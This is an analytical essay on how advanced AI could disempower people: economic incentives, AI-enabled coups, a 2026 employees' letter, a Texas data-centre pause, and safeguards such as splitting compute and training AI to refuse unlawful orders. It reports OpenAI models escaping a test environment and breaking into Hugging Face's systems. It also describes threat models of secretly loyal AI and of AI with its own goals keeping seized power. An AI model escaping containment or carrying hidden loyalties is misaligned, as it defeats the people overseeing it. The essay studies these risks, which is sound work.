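These systems may not correct each other. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on the government for money, while the government would no longer depend on them for taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because solving the economic problem makes the political one worse. The companies could also spend their growing wealth on persuading politicians not to tax them.

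*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI technology keeps advancing uninterrupted while people lose power. That is a strong assumption, because millions of people who lost their jobs might elect governments that banned the technology, or there might be strikes, sabotage or war. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that those who resist lose out to those who don't, so a ban in one country would move the industry to another. This is plausible for a single country. A backlash in several leading countries at once could stop the process, but it would have to come while people still had the means to enforce a ban.

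### When investing in people stops paying

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) is more concerned with the people who stay in charge. Markets now reward companies and governments for investing in ordinary people, because they are the workers and the customers. *The Intelligence Curse* predicts that companies will first stop hiring junior staff and then lay off increasingly senior ones. Land, capital and control of AI would come to matter more than labour. Those who held them would lose their incentive to invest in everyone else, much as some oil-rich states neglect their citizens.

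Suppose a government spends $100,000 on a child's education, which raises the tax the child later pays by $150,000. Even a ruler who cares only about revenue then has a reason to build schools. If AI takes the jobs and the education raises tax by only $20,000, the same ruler loses $80,000 per child and would do better to build data centres.

The argument assumes that the AI obeys its owners. If it does not, the owners could end up as powerless as everyone else. The argument also largely leaves out rulers who support people for reasons other than revenue, as rich countries already do with pensioners.

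Supporting people would also become much cheaper. If an economy doubled five times, it would be 32 times larger, and giving everyone today's standard of living would take about 3 per cent of its output. A ruler would gain very little by letting people starve, which is a good reason to doubt that neglect would go that far. But this would not restore people's influence, because they would depend on someone else choosing to give them that share.

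### A coup without soldiers or staff

A coup normally needs many people to go along with it. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI systems could remove this obstacle if they surpass the best human experts at skills such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. According to the paper, heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies are the most likely to attempt such a coup, which could happen even in an established democracy.

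Davidson and colleagues describe three ways people could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal only to him, so that nobody in the chain of command could refuse his illegal orders. Someone who helps to build an AI could secretly make it loyal to them. The army or civil service would adopt the system after it passed the usual tests, and it would later act for that person. Or a few senior people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use its advice, weapons designs and hacking skills to gain power until nobody could stop them.

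All this depends on AI much better than today's, and replacing soldiers would also require capable robots. Someone with a brilliant AI adviser but no army would still have to persuade people who have one. But AI would not have to replace everyone. Petrograd's garrison brought down the tsar because refusal to obey orders spread from regiment to regiment, and a few thousand robots that follow orders might be enough to stop a similar mutiny from spreading.

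One reader of *AI-enabled coups* argued that a person staging such a coup would have to trust the AI to seize power for him, and could not easily use people to control it at the same time. An AI with its own goals could then keep the power. That risk might deter a careful plotter, but a reckless one would endanger everyone else as well as himself.

Unlike gradual disempowerment, a coup has someone to blame. A law can forbid officials from building an AI loyal to one person, and a court can punish those who do. But gradual disempowerment can happen through thousands of companies each making a sensible decision to use more AI, which the law could prevent only by restricting AI use in general.

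### Will institutions slow AI down?

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect much less upheaval. They think AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. Inventing a method, turning it into a useful product and getting people to adopt it are separate steps, and each takes time. They argue that where mistakes are serious, adoption lags decades behind what the technology can do, because organisations and regulators limit how fast it is adopted. They also warn that a model's exam results are a poor guide to its economic effects. If they are right, existing institutions can keep people in control, and there will be time to adapt those institutions.

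oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, replies that AI may arrive gradually at first without being normal. She concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to the truth about the labour market in 2035. But even a slow change can end with machines doing all the work. Electricity took decades to spread, and it never learned to run the power company.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about the limits on AI's speed is strongest for hospitals, courts and other places where an outsider has to approve each new use. But those limits largely consist of people, such as doctors who distrust a new tool, insurers who want more evidence and inspectors who have not yet signed off. These people will slow AI down only while they keep their jobs and the right to say no. An AI company using AI for its own research needs hardly any outside approval, so its own staff may be best placed to slow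 it down.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, warning that AI research might soon become automated and speed up beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" progress, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the letter came after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

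A count quoted by thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, gives a rough idea of how many staff had signed by that evening:

| Company | Signers | Staff listed on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google's AI staff | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter is weak evidence that staff can restrain their employers, because many of the employers wanted the same thing.

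*Pacing the Frontier* may still have made a later refusal easier. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works elsewhere, wrote beside his signature that it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. The electrician who would resign only if 299 others did also needs to know what her colleagues think. But a worker deciding whether to strike can't count on colleagues she can't identify, and 267 of the first 1,134 signers were anonymous, according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir saved that day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026).

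The signers also disagree about what should happen next. thezvi quotes one OpenAI employee who says people may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, and another who opposes stopping. Nate Soares complained that the letter understated the danger. The letter's vagueness probably helped it attract signatures, but people who agree that there should be a way to slow or stop AI development may never agree on when to use it.

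Experts told Nolan that no single company could credibly slow down alone, because less cautious rivals would gain ground. Staff striking at only one company would face the same problem. Signers from several rival companies therefore matter more than the same number from one, but thezvi noted that SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, was conspicuously missing.

### What is a strike worth if AI can do the work?

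Anthropic said in research published in June 2026 that its Claude models already wrote the large majority of the code merged into its own software, Nolan reports. Suppose a tenth of a company's staff, roughly the share of Anthropic's staff who signed the letter, went on strike, and that this would once have slowed its research by 10 per cent. If AI could immediately take over nine-tenths of the strikers' work, research would slow by only 1 per cent, and a company racing its competitors might not negotiate.

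But the amount of code AI writes is a poor measure of how replaceable the staff are. People may still choose the experiments, notice when a result looks wrong and decide what goes into the next model. If nobody else could do these jobs, a strike by the few who do them could stop the company, however much code Claude wrote.

Staff leverage could rise before it falls. Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model in which wages rise at first as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. The power to strike might follow the same path, with the remaining staff becoming more valuable until AI could do most of their work too. Staff would be wise to ask for lasting protections early, because they may not realize their leverage has peaked until they have lost it.

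A researcher whose work was no longer needed could still warn a regulator that a model had a secret loyalty, but only if she could see it. A company that handed its research over to AI would lose most of the employees who could notice such a loyalty or go on strike.

### The Texas pause

In Texas, the state government withheld grid connections that AI companies needed. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott told regulators to audit every data centre waiting to join the main Texas grid, and to connect no more until they had finished, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). Companies had asked for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record demand, with about 90 per cent of it for data centres. Abbott cited concerns about electricity bills, grid reliability and water, rather than the power of AI.

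Before the pause, regulators asked 377 data centre companies about their water and power use, and only 28 answered, Jacobs reports in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*. By early November, the audit had answers from 93 per cent of 465 projects, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The surveys covered different lists, but the jump from 7 to 93 per cent suggests that companies cooperate much more readily when a regulator controls something they need.

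The pause did not apply to sites that generated their own power and stayed off the grid. Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*, finds that the projects going ahead have their own power and a customer, such as a plant Chevron is building for Microsoft without a grid connection. A company that could afford its own power station could therefore avoid the pause, but it would depend on gas suppliers and turbine makers instead of the grid.

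A self-sufficient AI would still need permission to pollute the air. On 21 September, Governor Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres as well, including those with their own gas plants. Campaigners then noticed that the agency was still clearing some construction permits. To enforce the order, the agency had to put people back into the process. According to La Nación, it said it suspended those permits, then shut down its automated filing system and made companies submit paper applications for staff to review.

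The agency resumed normal reviews on 16 November, more than three weeks before the audit's findings were due. SpaceX appears to have received the first permit, for a $24 billion project. The pause on grid connections still seemed to be in force on 28 November, according to The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. By then Abbott had lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep data centre approvals paused until the state passed new laws.

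The two orders show how self-sufficiency weakens some permits more than others. Refusing a grid connection largely enforces itself, because the site gets no power. If the site has its own power, the state can still refuse it an air permit, but someone then has to inspect the site, take the owner to court and, if necessary, send the police. An AI or a company that makes everything it needs would escape every self-enforcing permit, and the rest would work only as long as the state could enforce them against it.

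The Texas case also shows how much a permit depends on the officials who issue it. Abbott's August order listed what data centres had to disclose but not what they had to achieve, as The National Law Review's *Texas Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending a Statewide Audit* points out. Officials could use that discretion to stop a dangerous project or to approve a friend's.

### Leaving some steps to people

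An AI might leave an essential step of chipmaking to people as part of a bargain, but governments could also require by law that people do an essential step in both chipmaking and power generation. Governments would have to inspect factories for violations and protect workers' right to refuse collectively to do the work.

The main drawback of keeping human steps in an economy is slower growth. If two economies started at the same size, and the fully automated one doubled every 1.2 years while the one with human steps doubled every 1.5, the automated economy would be twice as large as the other after six years. It could spend some of the difference on weapons.

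For this reason, Kulveit and colleagues think that limits on AI will mostly buy time. The more a limit costs, the stronger the incentive to evade it. If only some countries accept limits, people may end up with the least power in the richest economies.

A human step in chipmaking would last longer than one in power generation. Anyone with enough money can build a power station, as the Texas companies did. But almost everyone who wants the most advanced chips depends on ASML's machines, so a human step there would slow competing companies and countries by similar amounts. The Dutch government and its allies would have to enforce the rule, and any country they cut off would have a strong reason to develop machines of its own.

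### Dividing control of computing

Another way to prevent one person from taking over is to make sure no one controls most of the AI. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI companies share their best systems with several groups, and that governments buy AI for critical uses from several independent suppliers. Legislators and the officials who buy these systems would have to insist on this even when one supplier was better or cheaper.

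Suppose each supplier has a 10 per cent chance of helping with a coup. If a government has three suppliers instead of one, and a coup needs at least two of them, the chance that enough suppliers help falls from 10 per cent to about 3 per cent. But if any one of them could seize power alone, the chance rises to 27 per cent. Dividing control therefore helps only if no supplier could seize power alone. The suppliers must also be independent, which they would not be if all three built their products on the same model.

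The government would pay for duplicate systems and for making them work together, and thieves would have more places to steal a powerful model from. Competition between companies helps keep control divided while they are evenly matched. But it could also end that division, because a company that gets ahead can use its better AI to improve faster and then buy or outgrow its rivals. Competition authorities would have to act before that happened.

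### Training AI to refuse unlawful orders

If AI systems replace soldiers and officials, developers could train them to refuse unlawful orders, as conscientious soldiers do. Copies of the same AI would tend to respond alike, so if the training worked, a ruler could not replace a copy that refused with a more obedient one, as a ruler could replace General Xu. For the same reason, if somebody had tampered with the training, none of the copies would refuse.

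Courts or legislators would have to define which orders are unlawful, though a ruler who controlled the legislature could legalize his orders before giving them. Independent auditors would have to check that AIs are trained to refuse unlawful orders, which auditors cannot yet do reliably. A Google DeepMind researcher who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wrote, in a comment quoted by thezvi, that people can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep behaving well when it matters.

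An honest government would lose little by accepting such a system, because it would seldom want to give unlawful orders. The main drawback would be mistakes. If the AI received a million lawful orders a year and wrongly refused one in 10,000, it would refuse 100 of them, perhaps some in battle. Generals who feared a less scrupulous enemy would want to remove the restriction.

Competition between AI companies could also weaken institutions' ability to check power. In an open letter, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees accused American officials of pressing AI companies to drop ethical limits on military uses, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating to accept an arrangement that Anthropic had rejected. The employees said officials were trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the others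 would give in. A law binding every supplier would prevent this, but the government that wanted the limits removed would help write and enforce it.

### Sharing ownership of the machines

If most income comes from machines, people could keep some of it by owning the machines, either directly or through a public fund. Legislators would have to set up the fund, tax offices and courts would have to protect it, and later governments would have to avoid draining it for other spending. Existing owners would bear most of the cost, though high taxes might also slow investment. Companies could build their next data centres in countries with lower taxes, so competition between countries would tend to shrink the fund unless they agreed on a minimum tax.

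A large initial share of capital can still shrink quickly. Suppose a public fund owns half of all automated capital and pays out all its profits, while the other owners reinvest theirs and double their capital every 1.2 years. After six years, the fund's share would be 3 per cent. If it paid out only a tenth of its profits and reinvested the rest, it would still own about 41 per cent. The public would therefore have to live on a small part of the fund's income during the fastest growth, or lose most of its stake. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of England's landed aristocrats, who began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

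People's power also depends on how the machines are owned. If a government owns them and sends everyone a monthly payment, it can threaten to stop paying those who oppose it. If companies own them and people hold voting shares that they cannot sell, people keep some say in what the companies do, though directors may find it easy to ignore millions of small shareholders.

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs own property. This would make it harder for people to keep their share of wealth, because an AI might need to spend much less of its income on upkeep than a person does and could reinvest the rest. Kulveit and colleagues suggest restricting what AIs may own, but a state could enforce this only while its courts and police still answered to people.
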